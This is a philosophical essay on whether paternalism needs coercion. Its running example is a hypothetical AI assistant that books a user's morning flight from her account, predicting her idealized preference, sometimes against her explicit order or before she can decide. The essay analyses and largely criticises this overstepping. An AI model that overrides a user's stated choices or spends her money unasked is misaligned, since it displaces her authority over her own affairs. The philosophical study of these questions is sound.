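# Non-coercive paternalism: substituting judgment without restricting liberty

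## Paternalism, idealized preferences and the case of the booked flight

Paternalism is, roughly, interfering with other people for their own good, as a parent does with a child. Gerald Dworkin's *Paternalism* entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists helmet laws for motorcyclists, bans on swimming at beaches without a lifeguard, and doctors who keep the truth about an illness from the patient. Most of the familiar cases involve force, threats or concealment. Some philosophers hold that paternalism can also be non-coercive, using none of these, when one party leaves every option open but substitutes its own judgment for another's on a matter that is the other's to decide. *Paternalism*, a review of an essay collection in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, reports growing agreement that paternalistic acts need not involve coercion or the removal of choice. Philosophers still disagree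 about what such acts must involve, and the dispute now bears on software, because an AI assistant with access to someone's bank account can act on what she would want if she knew more and thought longer.

Take Mara, whose assistant can spend from her account. She has a trip to make, and two flights would get her there: one in the morning, and a cheaper one that lands late at night. The assistant books the morning flight because it predicts that a calm and well-informed Mara would prefer it. It tells her at once. She can cancel free of charge, and the late flight stays on sale at the same fare, so a minute's work would put her back where she was. Nobody earns a commission on the morning seat. The case comes in five versions, which differ in what Mara had said or thought beforehand:

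- (A) Mara said only "arrange my trip".
- (B) Mara ordered the cheap late flight, knowing when it landed and how she would travel on from the airport.
- (C) Mara had not yet considered the matter, and the assistant books before she can, because it expects her to choose badly.
- (D) Mara had told the assistant to book what she would choose if she thought it through.
- (E) Mara ordered the late flight without knowing that the last train leaves before it lands.

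The assistant buys the same seat in every case, but the purchase goes against something Mara said only in B and E. D is the only case in which she had asked for the kind of prediction the assistant acts on.

### What a calm and well-informed Mara would want

A person's idealized preferences are the ones she would have under improved conditions, such as full information, sound reasoning and calm reflection. In *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour*, the economist John Harsanyi distinguishes manifest preferences from true preferences. Manifest preferences show in what people do and may rest on false beliefs, careless logic or strong emotion. True preferences are his version of idealized preferences, the ones a person would have if she knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care and were in a state of mind that favours rational choice.

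Harsanyi was defending a utilitarianism that measures people's good by their own preferences, a principle he calls preference autonomy. He wanted the distinction so that this principle would not give everyone a duty to help satisfy utterly unreasonable wants. So when we say that someone wants a thing that is bad for her, he thinks we can only mean that her own deeper preferences conflict with what she is now trying to get. Much of the attraction for anyone building an assistant is that the correction is supposed to be based on Mara's own standards and nobody else's.

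Harsanyi's definition combines several improvements that can occur separately. The simplest is correcting a factual mistake. His later paper *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods* describes Ron, who has a bad case of pneumonia and asks for medicine B because he falsely believes it is the best treatment. B would do nothing for him, and he needs medicine A. Ron's actual preference is for B, but his informed preference is for A. Version E of the flight case has the same structure but involves trains.

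Reasoning is separate from information, since Mara could know every relevant fact and still miscalculate, for example by comparing the two airfares but leaving out the taxi fare that the late flight would add. Self-control is separate too. Harsanyi gives the example of a drug addict who concludes after careful thought that he would be much better off without the drug, but seldom has the willpower to refuse it. If he shows a serious desire to stop, for instance by seeking medical help, Harsanyi treats his considered judgment as his informed preference, regardless of what he does when the urge comes. If the addict decides after careful thought to keep using the drug, Harsanyi accepts that too. Mara would have a milder version of this problem if she always resolved to fly in the morning but, once she had the booking page open, always picked the later flight so she could sleep in.

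That leaves reflection on values. Harsanyi mentions Freud, who refused strong painkillers in his last and very painful illness because he preferred to "think in torment" rather than lose the ability to think clearly. Facts about the drugs could not settle how much clear thinking was worth to him, just as a timetable cannot settle how much Mara should care about saving money compared with arriving rested. Dworkin calls correcting a person's means weak paternalism and correcting her ends strong paternalism. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that people construct their preferences from values, norms and reasons, so a preference is evidence about those things and a stand-in for them. If that is right, then in version C Mara may have no preference about the flights for the assistant to find, only the values, norms and reasons from which she would have formed one.

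Harsanyi acknowledges that informed preferences are theoretical constructs, which nobody can observe as they would a choice. This hardly matters for Ron, whose preference is easy to infer because he wants to get well, and A works while B doesn't. The inference is harder in cases of self-control, where one has to decide which of Mara's conflicting preferences represents her, and hardest in cases involving values. The claim that she would prefer the morning flight if she were calm and well informed can be close to certain in version E but little better than a guess in version B.

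One can also ask what the idealized preference is a preference about. Near the end of the earlier paper Harsanyi argues that people attach real value to choosing freely, and he puts this into his arithmetic. Let W₁ be the utility of the better outcome, W₂ that of the worse one, and V, a positive number, the utility of having a free personal choice. The course that leads to the worse outcome is then equally permissible so long as

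W₂ + V ≥ W₁.

He is concerned with the utility of a whole society, and he worries about a morality so strict that nobody could read a novel while there were poor people to help. But the same calculation can be applied to one person. Suppose that, for the calm and informed Mara, the morning flight is worth 10, the late flight 8, and making the choice herself 3. A late flight she chooses herself is then worth 11, more than a morning flight somebody else picks. The assistant could be right about which flight she would prefer and still be wrong, by her own reflective standards, to book it unasked. Free cancellation complicates this a little, because Mara still makes the final decision and perhaps keeps some part of the 3.

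### Where idealized preferences stand among the aims for an AI system

Making a system's behaviour fit what people want or value is usually called alignment in AI research. The term leaves open which of their wants or values the system should fit. Gabriel (2020) sets out six candidates in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, and discusses them mostly for the simple case of one person and one system.

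If the system followed instructions, it would book the late flight in B and E and have very little to go on in A. Gabriel objects that such a system takes instructions too literally. He cites King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold, and a program trained to maximise its score in a boat-racing game, which circled collecting points and never finished the race. A system that follows expressed intentions does better because it works out what the person meant. That may be enough for version E, if Mara meant to reach her destination that night. As Gabriel points out, it does not help when the intention itself is misinformed or irrational.

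The next candidate is revealed preferences, those that a person's behaviour shows. If Mara has taken the cheap late flight nine times out of ten, the system books it again. Much of the appeal is that the data are easy to get, but the inference from them is weak, because many different sets of goals could make the same behaviour the best choice. People also choose things that harm them, hold preferences about how others should live, and learn to want less when life has given them little. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), which adopts Gabriel's list, says existing systems rely heavily on what users' choices or clicks suggest, and reports an emerging consensus that this is not sufficient.

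Informed preferences come fourth, and Gabriel calls them "ideal preferences" in his abstract. The system does what the person would want it to do "if I were rational and informed". Mara's assistant belongs in this category. Gabriel's notion is narrower than Harsanyi's. It covers information and instrumental rationality, meaning skill in choosing suitable means to given ends, but doesn't explicitly include calm. He considers a richer idea of reason, on which devoting one's life to counting blades of grass would be irrational, but sets it aside because philosophers disagree about whether reason selects ends at all and, if so, which ones.

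Even the narrow version troubles Gabriel. To apply it, designers have to put what he calls a "corrective lens" over the preferences they observe, so the system no longer learns only from what people do. Someone has to decide how much Mara would know, how calm she would be, and which of her habits count as errors. Gabriel also takes from Hume the point that a perfectly informed and instrumentally rational person can still want to hurt herself or somebody else.

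The last two candidates depend less on her preferences. Under interest or well-being, the system does what is objectively best for the person, so it might choose the morning flight for the sake of Mara's sleep even if an informed Mara would rather have the money. Under values, it does what it morally ought to do, as the individual or society defines that, and can consider the welfare of other people and the natural world. Gabriel favours this last approach, largely because moral principles can combine some direction by the user with limits on what the system may do. He therefore doesn't endorse acting on informed preferences alone. He objects mostly that people can have informed preferences for bad ends, and that these preferences are harder to establish by observation. Whether a person might resent someone acting on what she would want if informed is a separate question.

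### Dworkin's three conditions

For that, one needs a definition of paternalism. Dworkin proposes that X acts paternalistically towards Y by doing Z, or by omitting to do it, when three conditions hold:

1. Interference: Z interferes with Y's liberty or autonomy.
2. Consent: Y has not consented.
3. Motive: X's only reason is a belief that Z will make Y better off, or will serve Y's interests, values or good in some way.

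The motive condition is easily met here if a prediction made by software can count as a belief, since the assistant books the seat because of a prediction about what Mara would prefer. The condition would fail if the assistant had also booked the seat to earn a commission from the airline, though Dworkin wonders whether the word "only" in the condition is too strong, given that people often act from mixed motives.

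Dworkin writes "without" consent rather than "against" it, so his condition also holds when a person doesn't know what is being done to her and has neither agreed nor refused. It therefore holds in version C, where Mara has had no chance to say anything, and in B, where she said something else. Version D is harder to classify, because she agreed in advance to a way of choosing, though not to this flight. In A, whether she consented depends on how much "arrange my trip" covers. Dworkin's chapter "Defining Paternalism", reprinted in Schramme (2015), *New Perspectives on Paternalism and Health Care*, raises a further question that matters for A, which is whether the test is that Y has in fact consented or that X believes so. The two tests give different results if an assistant wrongly believes that Mara's three words gave it full discretion.

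Dworkin calls interference "the trickiest to capture" of the conditions. Threats, lies and withholding information that a person has a right to have are clear cases. He writes "liberty or autonomy" because a doctor who lies to a patient is a standard example of a paternalist, though it is debatable whether the lie takes away any liberty. He then gives two cases that he finds hard even with the wider wording.

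In one case, a father doubts that one of his children can handle money, so he leaves that child's share to another child, with instructions to use it in the first child's best interests. The distrusted child had no legal claim to the inheritance, so it is hard to name a liberty that the father has interfered with, and on most conceptions of autonomy the child's autonomy is intact too. In the other case, a wife hides her sleeping pills so that her husband, who may be suicidal, cannot take them. She acts for his good and without his consent, but the pills are hers. In the version in Schramme's collection, the spouses' roles are reversed, and Dworkin observes that the wife has no right to have her husband's pills kept in plain view, although the husband does in some sense substitute his judgment for hers.

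Mara's flight is unclear for nearly the opposite reason. The distrusted child and the suicidal husband have no claim on the thing that someone keeps from them. Mara has every claim, since the trip and the money are both hers, but the assistant keeps nothing from her. Both flights are open to her at the fares they had before. If liberty is a matter of what a person is able to do, the interference is hard to find, unless the minute she spends on cancelling counts as one. (Whether paternalism needs any loss of liberty in the first place is a long argument of its own.)

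The charge is stronger when it appeals to autonomy, though how much stronger depends on what autonomy means. Dworkin works through the possible meanings for the case of lies. If autonomy is a person's relationship to her own goals and values, a lie about how to reach a goal leaves it intact and only makes her less likely to succeed. On that definition, the booking harms Mara even less than a lie would, because the assistant has told her the truth, her goals haven't changed, and her chances of meeting them may have improved. But Dworkin also gives the Kantian objection to paternalistic lies, that rational creatures have a right to determine for themselves both their ends and the means to those ends. Picking a flight is determining a means, and in version B Mara had already picked one. On this view, the assistant interfered as soon as it paid for the morning seat, and free cancellation only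 lets her undo what it did.

Choosing between these readings requires deciding whether the choice of flight was Mara's alone, which is a question about her rights. Dworkin accepts that if we must settle such questions before applying the conditions, "paternalism" is not a purely descriptive word. He also thinks the definition should suit the problem, so one analysis might work for doctors and patients and another for a state that wants to ban unhealthy food. An assistant with someone's bank details presents a different problem from either. It also differs from helmet laws in at least one way, because Mara can undo the decision before it costs her anything.

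## Whether paternalism needs a loss of liberty

On the liberty view, an act is paternalistic only if it restricts the person's freedom to act. A kind motive and a lack of consent are not enough. Since Mara has lost a minute at most, the view seems to imply that the assistant was not paternalistic in any of the five versions. Anyone who thinks it was, at least in version B, needs to explain what is wrong with the liberty view.

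### The case for the liberty view

Much of the view's authority comes from John Stuart Mill, whose *On Liberty* (1859) opposes the use of power over people for their own good. Hausman (2018) points out in *Efficacious and Ethical Public Paternalism* that Mill was writing about coercion and said little about milder measures such as posted warnings. The word "paternalism" did not yet exist. Later philosophers kept his focus, and until about 2000 most of them defined paternalism as involving coercion or a limit on freedom. That history doesn't make the view correct, but there are good reasons to hold it.

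One reason to require a loss of liberty is that it keeps the concept of paternalism descriptive. Dworkin, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, recommends looking first for a definition free of value judgments and accepting a normative one only if that fails. We can usually check whether a law removes an option or raises its price, so two people who disagree about helmet laws can agree that the laws are paternalistic and then argue about whether they are justified. If the definition mentions decisions that are "properly" someone's own, they have to settle who has a right to what before they can call the laws paternalistic.

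The liberty view also ties paternalism to a wrong people already recognise. Nearly everybody accepts that forcing or threatening a competent adult needs a justification. On this view, such treatment is paternalistic when the justification offered is the adult's own good.

A definition of paternalism can leave out loss of liberty without making every kindness suspect, because it can still require more than a wish to help. The economist Richard Thaler once wrote that someone who gives a stranger accurate directions to the subway is "acting as a paternalist in our usage". Hausman calls this an egregious example of an unhelpful definition, because it leaves unexplained why anyone would have qualms about paternalism. He is right, but the example only counts against equating paternalism with helpfulness.

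### Acts that leave every option open

Suppose the assistant had bought nothing but had left the late flight out of the results it showed Mara. A defender of the liberty view can agree with Dworkin that this may be interference, because an option Mara doesn't know about isn't really open to her. That is reasonable, but nobody knows about every flight. To say which omissions count as interference, the defender has to ask which facts Mara was entitled to know, so the definition is no longer purely descriptive.

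Benevolent lies are harder for the liberty view to accommodate. Many lies, as Dworkin observes, make an option more difficult to take without adding to its drawbacks, and they hide the difficulty from the person. One could stretch "restriction" to cover those. But some lies don't influence any choice. Dworkin gives the example of a physician who tells a woman that her husband died instantly when his car went off a bridge, though he actually died a ghastly death. It is hard to name any option she has lost. Defenders of the liberty view can reply that the physician wrongs her by lying and that we needn't also call it paternalism. That reply leaves out that the physician decided on her behalf how much truth she could bear, which distinguishes this lie from one told for profit.

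The liberty view does better with bribes. Imagine that a friend offers Mara £50 to take the morning flight, purely because she would sleep better. Hausman notes that positive incentives enlarge the set of choices, and Mara can indeed do everything she could do before, or fly in the morning and be £50 richer. She may find the offer patronising, but the friend has only changed what she is choosing between and has left the weighing to her. It seems defensible to say that this isn't paternalism. (Shiffrin would make an exception for options that a person has asked not to be given.)

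Other offers are more open to objection. In "Avoiding Paternalism" (2006), the philosopher Peter de Marneffe imagines a government that provides free psychotherapy to help gay and lesbian people change their sexual orientation. The policy's only justification is that it would make their lives happier. He writes that some may think this objectionably paternalistic if the intended beneficiaries don't want it, even though it limits nobody's choices. Cornell quotes the example in *A Third Theory of Paternalism* and has no doubt that it is paternalistic. Nobody has to accept the therapy, but people would resent the official judgment behind it.

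Shiffrin defines paternalism by its motive. De Marneffe objects, as Cornell reports, that this definition is in tension with Shiffrin's own defense of the unconscionability doctrine, under which courts may refuse to enforce grossly unfair contracts. Shiffrin defends the doctrine by finding a rationale for it that isn't paternalistic. But if paternalism lies in the motive, such a rationale doesn't show that the doctrine isn't paternalistic, because judges may still apply it out of a belief that people can't look after themselves. If the rationale does show this, then paternalism depends on something other than motive. The objection is strongest for laws, which many people make for mixed reasons and which one can usually justify in several ways. It matters less for Mara's flight, because the only reason anyone could give for preferring the morning seat is her own good, so the motive and the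 available justification are the same.

### Nudges and the need for a new definition

Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein made non-coercive paternalism famous with their book *Nudge* (2008). They call the way options are laid out "choice architecture". A nudge is any feature of that layout that predictably changes what people do without forbidding an option or altering their economic incentives much. It must also be "easy and cheap to avoid". Putting fruit at eye level in a cafeteria is a nudge, and so is enrolling employees in a pension scheme unless they opt out.

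Thaler and Sunstein call their position libertarian paternalism. It is libertarian because nobody loses an option and refusing is easy. It is paternalist because the planners, in a passage that Cornell quotes, "are not trying to track people's anticipated choices" and are deliberately moving people towards what is good for them. Thaler and Sunstein add that this means good by those people's own judgment. The name therefore contradicts the view that paternalism requires a loss of liberty.

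Their explanation fits Mara's assistant, though oddly. The assistant tracks the choices that a calmer and better-informed Mara would make. When it expects the real Mara to choose differently, as in version C, it moves her away from her anticipated choice, just as the planners do. Riccardo Rebonato's definition of libertarian paternalism, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, fits the assistant even more closely. He describes interventions that exploit people's biases to influence their decisions, in an easily reversible way, towards what they would choose under idealised conditions.

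Dworkin doubts that nudges are paternalistic. He says a warning label on a cigarette packet doesn't interfere with any smoker's liberty or autonomy, and that "benevolence" would do as well as "paternalism" in Thaler and Sunstein's term "libertarian paternalism". But warning labels are the easiest case for this view. Hausman objects that Thaler and Sunstein use "nudge" for almost every influence short of coercion, so that slipping LSD into someone's drink could count as one. He separates eleven methods, from informing people and calming them down to confusing them with fallacious arguments and brainwashing them with subliminal images. He reserves "nudge" for changing the circumstances of a choice to neutralise or exploit flaws in how people deliberate. "Benevolence" seems an incomplete description of exploiting such a flaw, even for a kind purpose.

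Behavioural economists have documented common failures of reasoning, which apparently make it possible to benefit people by correcting or overriding their judgments. Policies that do so look paternalistic, but on the traditional view they are not, because they restrict nobody's liberty. In *Behavioural Economics and Paternalism*, Hausman (2018) proposes a revised definition. As he words it in his other 2018 paper, a policy is paternalistic if it aims to benefit a person by replacing a judgment or action that is properly hers with the policy-maker's view of what she should do.

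Cafeteria nudges can meet this definition. Giving people information doesn't, because in Hausman's view someone who informs people isn't trying to replace their judgment. If we read "assistant" for "policy-maker", the booking in version B easily meets the definition, since the assistant replaced Mara's judgment about the right flight with its own, for her benefit. Hausman's definition lacks the descriptive simplicity of the liberty view, because someone has to decide what is "properly" Mara's.

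People who accept that nudges are paternalistic may still think them milder than force. Cornell disputes this with two stories about a woman who works too much. In one, her husband reschedules her meeting, rents a sailing boat and goes to her office, where he takes the briefcase out of her hands and pulls her to the door over her meek protests. In the other, he always respects her decisions, but he hides her BlackBerry where she is likely to forget it, stalls work messages and urges their daughter to call and say she misses her. Cornell finds the hiding and stalling more objectionable, although it is less forceful, and concludes that coercion isn't what makes paternalism wrong.

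The comparison is imperfect because the hiding is habitual and deceitful, while the sailing trip happens once and in the open. Cornell grants that such background matters. Still, the stories cast doubt on measuring a person's complaint by counting the options she has left. Mara's assistant is more like the husband with the boat, because it acts first and tells her about it openly.

### Advice that comes too early

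Instead of booking first, the assistant could give Mara its reasons and let her decide. Tsai (2014), in *Rational Persuasion as Paternalism*, argues that giving reasons can be paternalistic, even though most people regard it as the respectful way to influence someone. On his account, this happens when the persuader distrusts the other person's ability to recognise or weigh reasons that bear on her own good, conveys that distrust, and intervenes in a matter that is hers. Begon, in *Recent Work on Paternalism*, explains that reasons given too soon can pre-empt the person's deliberation. Even if the reasons are excellent and she agrees with all of them, she has lost the chance to work the matter out for herself.

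Suppose that in version C the assistant doesn't buy anything. Before Mara has looked at a timetable, it sends her a complete case for the morning flight, including a reminder of how tired she was last time. On Tsai's account this could be paternalistic, particularly if the message implied that she would otherwise get it wrong. It would be much harder to object to a one-line message in version E saying that the last train leaves before the flight lands, because that gives Mara a fact and leaves the thinking to her. A designer who took Tsai seriously might have the assistant show fares and arrival times first, and recommend a flight only when Mara asked.

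Some philosophers explain the problem differently, and Hausman denies that informing people is paternalistic at all. *Rational Persuasion, Paternalism, and Respect*, a reply to Tsai, agrees that persuasion can be disrespectful, but holds that objectionable persuasion is wrong because it goes against the person's will. On that account, the early message would be wrong only if Mara had wanted to think undisturbed. Bondy (2024) argues that if persuasion is paternalistic, it is only epistemically paternalistic, meaning that it interferes with someone's inquiry for the sake of her own knowledge.

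Holding back is also open to objection. In *The Ethics of Persuasion*, Galley (2026) treats persuading people as an essential way of recognising their rational agency. Galley is writing about moral questions, and choosing a flight is not one, but it would hardly be more respectful to give Mara no reasons because she seemed too poor a reasoner to be worth persuading.

If Tsai is right, an assistant that advises before acting can still be paternalistic. But his argument is a stronger objection to the booking in version C, because with advice, however early, nothing happens until Mara decides.

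### Influencing Mara's choice and making it for her

A nudge works through the person's own choice. The student in the cafeteria sees the fruit first but still has to choose to take it. Mara makes no such choice when the assistant books her flight.

So a conclusion about whether nudges are acceptable doesn't automatically apply to the booking. Critics of nudges complain that people don't notice them, that they harness bad reasoning, or that they are manipulative. The assistant told Mara what it had done, and it didn't need to exploit any weakness of hers to buy the ticket. It could escape all three complaints and still have made the choice for her, which a nudge in the cafeteria doesn't do.

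The main defence of nudges doesn't carry over to an assistant that chooses for the user either. Sunstein (2013), in *The Storrs Lectures*, calls choice architecture "pervasive and inevitable", which suggests that there is little point in objecting to it as such. Koralus (2025), in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, is unconvinced, and compares this to saying that urban planning is inevitable because people live in cities, when many old cities took shape gradually. Even if Sunstein is right, his argument doesn't justify an assistant in buying a flight unasked, because an assistant that lists two flights has to put one of them first but doesn't have to buy either.

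Nudgers also have their own reason for letting people refuse. Sunstein writes in *Paternalism and Behavioral Economics* that people who reject a nudge may well have good reasons, and that it is their life. In version B, Mara had in effect refused the morning flight before the assistant booked it.

### Whether free cancellation makes the booking a default

Automatic pension enrolment is a familiar nudge in which an employer takes money out of employees' pay before they have chosen anything, and lets them opt out afterwards. If that is acceptable, it may seem fussy to object to a flight that Mara can cancel in a minute.

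The comparison is fairly good in version A. Mara has asked for a trip and left the flight open, so some flight has to be the default, just as a new employee has to start either in the scheme or out of it. One could instead require people to choose before they continue, but Koralus notes that this arguably has a coercive element too. An assistant that did nothing until Mara had approved every detail would also be of little use to her.

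The comparison fails in version B because a default is for people who haven't said what they want, and Mara has. She is like an employee who opts out of the scheme, then finds that the firm has enrolled her anyway and that she must fill in another form to leave. However short that form is, the firm has overridden her. The same is true of version E, though there she has more reason to be grateful. In version C, Mara hasn't said what she wants, but only because the assistant booked before she could. Version D is different because she chose the rule herself, and cancellation only protects her against a bad prediction.

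Pension defaults are also impersonal. Hausman isn't much troubled by the charge that nudges are disrespectful, because nudges address weaknesses that most people share. He compares them to handrails on steps. He says the case would be different if a policy singled out some social group as particularly prone to bad choices, and in version C the assistant singles out Mara.

Free cancellation gives Mara back her money and her choice of flights, provided that she reads the message and takes a minute to cancel. Koralus makes a similar point about employees who never look at the pension paperwork, since they recover their full choice only by spending time on the form. Defaults work partly because people stick with whatever is already in place. If Mara keeps the morning seat, she may prefer it, or she may never have got round to changing it.

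Telling her about the booking doesn't remove this doubt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a study of end-of-life care in which a default had no less effect when people knew it had been chosen for its likely influence on their decisions. The strength of such effects is disputed, and Koralus cites researchers who find no evidence that nudging works after they adjust for publication bias. Her approval afterwards would not prove much either. Hausman notes that people may approve of having been steered to one option when they would have approved just as readily of being steered to another.

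A defender of the liberty view could still insist that the lost minute is a restriction. Joel Feinberg, whom Begon quotes, denied that any interference with personal sovereignty is a "trivial interference". But the minute seems the wrong thing to complain about. If a software fault had booked the wrong flight, Mara would lose the same minute and be just as annoyed, but she could not say that anyone had treated her like a child.

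The assistant could also have used Mara's inertia in the opposite direction, by placing a free hold on the morning seat that lapsed that evening unless she confirmed it. If she did nothing, she would have no ticket, so she would fly in the morning only if she had said yes.

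## Shiffrin: taking over decisions that belong to someone else

Mara would lose the same minute whether a software fault or a well-meaning assistant booked the flight. If only the assistant treats her like a child, the difference must come from why it did so. In a 2000 article in *Philosophy and Public Affairs*, the philosopher Seana Shiffrin based a definition of paternalism on reasons of this kind.

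Shiffrin needed the definition to defend the unconscionability doctrine against critics who complain that judges use it to protect adults from their own bad bargains. She answers that a judge may simply be unwilling to help one person exploit another. That reason concerns the court's own conduct and requires no opinion about whether the weaker party can look after herself. So if paternalism depends on motive, the judge isn't acting paternalistically, even though the ruling helps the weaker party.

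### The definition

On Shiffrin's account, X behaves paternalistically towards Y, by doing something or by failing to do it, when four conditions hold:

1. Aim: X means to have, or to avoid, an effect on Y or on Y's sphere of legitimate agency, which is Shiffrin's term for the matters that are rightly a person's own to decide.
2. Substitution: X puts her own judgment or agency in place of Y's.
3. Subject: the behaviour concerns Y's own interests, or matters legitimately under Y's control.
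4. Superiority: X acts on the grounds that her judgment or agency in those matters is, or probably is, better than Y's in some respect.

Groll (2018) points out in *Paternalism and Rights* that Shiffrin applies her account of paternalism only to competent adults. Shiffrin wouldn't call it paternalism if a father refused to let his ten-year-old go to a deafening concert.

The aim condition excludes side effects. A stranger who buys the last seat on the late flight takes an option away from Mara, but he isn't trying to affect her.

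One person can substitute either their judgment or their agency for another's. Including agency covers cases where someone takes over another person's task without disagreeing about what should happen. In *Paternalism and our Rational Powers*, Cholbi (2016) says that someone who substitutes their judgment for another person's inserts it between that person's judgment and actions, breaking the usual causal link. He calls accounts like Shiffrin's "rational will" views because they hold that paternalism intrudes on a person's judgment or will, whether or not it restricts her liberty.

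The superiority condition requires less arrogance than it seems to. Cholbi notes that someone may think she is better than a friend at managing money but no better at choosing food, and that she needn't consider herself an expert on money either. So Mara's assistant would meet the condition even if it ranked its forecast above her choice only about flights.

It is unclear whether software can regard its judgment as superior to anyone's. Cholbi compares paternalism to cruelty, which we define by a state of mind although people can be cruel by accident. This comparison helps with a person who doesn't notice her own condescension, but less with a program that may have no attitudes. It seems simpler to look at the rule the program follows. An assistant that acts on its own estimate whenever the estimate conflicts with the user's choice is treating the estimate as better, and its designers presumably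 believed it was.

### Five cases and what they leave out

Suppose a friend asks for help building some shelves, and you refuse because you think learning carpentry would do her good and you don't trust her to learn without a push. You haven't coerced her or withheld anything she had a claim to, but Shiffrin still counts the refusal as paternalistic. As Begon explains, it would not be paternalistic if you had refused because helping was inconvenient, even though your friend would go without your help in either case.

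A paternalist can even give people more freedom. Someone may ask not to have certain options because too much choice overwhelms him or because he is afraid of giving in to temptation. If a friend provides them anyway, thinking a test will improve his character, she gives him more choices but overrules him about which choices he wanted. In a mild example from *On the Normative Connection between Paternalism and Rights* (Sheintul, 2022), Sam tells his co-worker Amy that he dislikes reading for leisure and doesn't want a book for his birthday, and Amy buys him one because she thinks he is missing out.

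Paternalism can also occur when the two people agree about what is good. A smoker wants to quit, and his friend hides his cigarettes without asking. She accepts his judgment that he should stop but distrusts his ability to act on it. Her superiority may be very limited. Fahmy observes in *Kantian Perspectives* that it may come only from not being addicted to nicotine. Fahmy adds that if the friend had offered to hide the cigarettes and the smoker had accepted, she would not have substituted her judgment or agency for his.

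One can remove the theft from this case as well. In *What's Special About the Insult of Paternalism?*, Fox (2019) imagines that Angus is trying to quit, and his brother Malcolm buys every carton of Angus's favourite brand from the local shops each morning. Malcolm violates none of Angus's rights and may even add to his freedom, since Angus wants to quit. Fox still finds this clearly paternalistic, because Malcolm bypasses Angus instead of talking to him.

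Shiffrin's other two cases are more controversial because nobody acts for the good of the person being interfered with. In one, a park ranger stops someone from attempting a difficult climb because the climber's spouse would be grief-stricken if he died. In the other, a man at a conference is muddling an important question, so another audience member cuts in and asks it more clearly. The man still has the floor and hasn't gone on too long. In both cases, someone takes over what was another person's to handle, believing that she will handle it better. According to Begon, few philosophers share Shiffrin's intuitions about these cases.

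### An insult to someone's agency

Shiffrin groups all these cases together because she thinks the paternalist in each one shows disrespect for the capacities that make someone an autonomous agent. The paternalist may fail to respect a person's capacity to judge, her capacity to act, or the "propriety" of her controlling what is legitimately hers. The smoker's friend fails to respect the smoker's capacity to act. The conference questioner could complain that it was his turn to speak, however badly he was doing.

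An objection based on respect applies more widely than most others. Fahmy notes that it gives us a reason to reject paternalism even when the paternalist violates no right, restricts no liberty and knows better. Mara would need an objection like that if the assistant's forecast about her proved correct.

Shiffrin thinks the insult comes from the motive. Cornell agrees that paternalism is insulting but doubts that a motive can make an act impermissible. In an example he borrows from Judith Jarvis Thomson, Alfred wants his dying wife to die sooner and buys what he takes to be poison, but it is the only cure for her illness. Surely he may give it to her, and his intention shows only that he is a bad man. By the same reasoning, if two assistants buy Mara the same seat and send her the same message, their reasons can't make one booking permissible and the other not.

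One could reply that "paternalistic", like "malicious", criticises the person who acts. Cornell finds this plausible but points out that people also use the word when deciding what to do, as when legislators reject a helmet law for being paternalistic.

An assistant's reason for making one booking affects how it would handle others. An assistant that buys the morning seat because Mara left the choice open would have bought the late one if she had asked for it, but an assistant that trusts its own forecast over her choices would not. The two may behave identically on a given day, but Mara has good reason to care which one has access to her bank account, and a designer has to choose between them in advance.

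### Whose sphere is it?

Jonathan Quong defines paternalism by a negative judgment of someone's ability to advance her own interests. In *Liberalism without Perfection* (2011), he argues that Shiffrin's appeal to spheres misclassifies cases. He imagines refusing to lend someone £50 for fear that the person will spend it on heroin. The refusal looks paternalistic, but the money belongs to Quong and is therefore in his sphere of control. He concludes that Shiffrin can't call the refusal paternalistic.

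Begon replies that the lender is trying to influence something in the borrower's domain, roughly what the borrower does with his own body. This seems right. The shelves case has the same structure, since the person who withheld their labour was also withholding something that belonged to them. Shiffrin's subject condition covers Y's interests as well as Y's sphere, so the lender's concern for the borrower's health is enough to meet it.

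Quong's example might work better against the substitution condition. Whether to lend the money was never the borrower's decision, so it isn't obvious whose judgment the lender has replaced. We can call this substitution only if we say that the lender used his decision about the money to settle the borrower's decision about heroin.

The same issue would come up if Mara's assistant refused to book the late flight and left her to buy it herself. The company that runs the assistant may have no duty to book every flight, just as Quong has no duty to lend £50. If the assistant refuses because it can't deal with that airline, Mara can complain only about the service. By Begon's reasoning, she can also complain about paternalism if it refuses because she would be tired the next day.

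Quong's example also points to a gap in the account, since, as Begon observes, Shiffrin doesn't explain how to work out what falls within a person's authority. Shiffrin accepts that a full account of paternalism would need a theory of "autonomy rights", meaning what a person has control over simply because she is an agent. Without that theory, the definition is easy to apply only when people already agree about whose decision it was. What falls within a person's authority can also change. Fox notes that a questioner who is unintelligible and long-winded enough loses his right to the floor, and that parents who are bad enough lose their right to make decisions for their children.

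Groll tries to avoid drawing the boundaries. In an example much like the £50 loan, Fatima's doctors have warned her that loud concerts may destroy her hearing, and her friend Rob hides his own car keys so that she can't drive to one. Fatima has no right to his car, but Groll thinks that a competent adult has a right to be the only person who acts solely or overridingly for that adult's good, and that anyone else needs authorisation to do so. We therefore need to know only why Rob hid the keys, not whether the concert was in Fatima's sphere. Presents and surprise parties are normally harmless because we can presume that they are welcome.

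Sheintul thinks this makes ordinary kindness look too much like a wrong that needs an excuse. If Sam had said that he loved reading, Amy could have bought him a book purely to please him, and it would be odd to explain her innocence by saying that he had waived a right against her. Giving him the unwanted book is wrong because Amy ignored a decision that was Sam's to make. So Sheintul returns to spheres and, following earlier work by Begon, suggests that Martha Nussbaum's list of central capabilities is a good place to start. The list includes health, education, play, intimate relationships, religious and political affiliations, and property. Decisions about these plausibly belong to the person whose life they shape.

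On this approach, Mara's choice of flight is clearly hers because the money is her property and the lost sleep affects her health. But a list of subjects doesn't determine how far her control over each one extends. If her employer were paying for the trip, the fare would be partly the employer's business, and the list alone couldn't determine how large a part. The missing theory matters little in Mara's case because she is travelling alone at her own expense. It would be a more serious problem for an assistant that arranged travel for a family or an office.

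### Must a paternalist care?

Fox thinks it is essential to paternalism that paternalists act for the sake of the person they interfere with, and that Shiffrin dropped this requirement in her search for a special insult. A low opinion of someone doesn't by itself move anyone to act. The woman who interrupts the questioner must also want something, perhaps to spare him embarrassment or only to let the audience hear a good answer. Fox would call the interruption paternalistic only if she did it for his sake.

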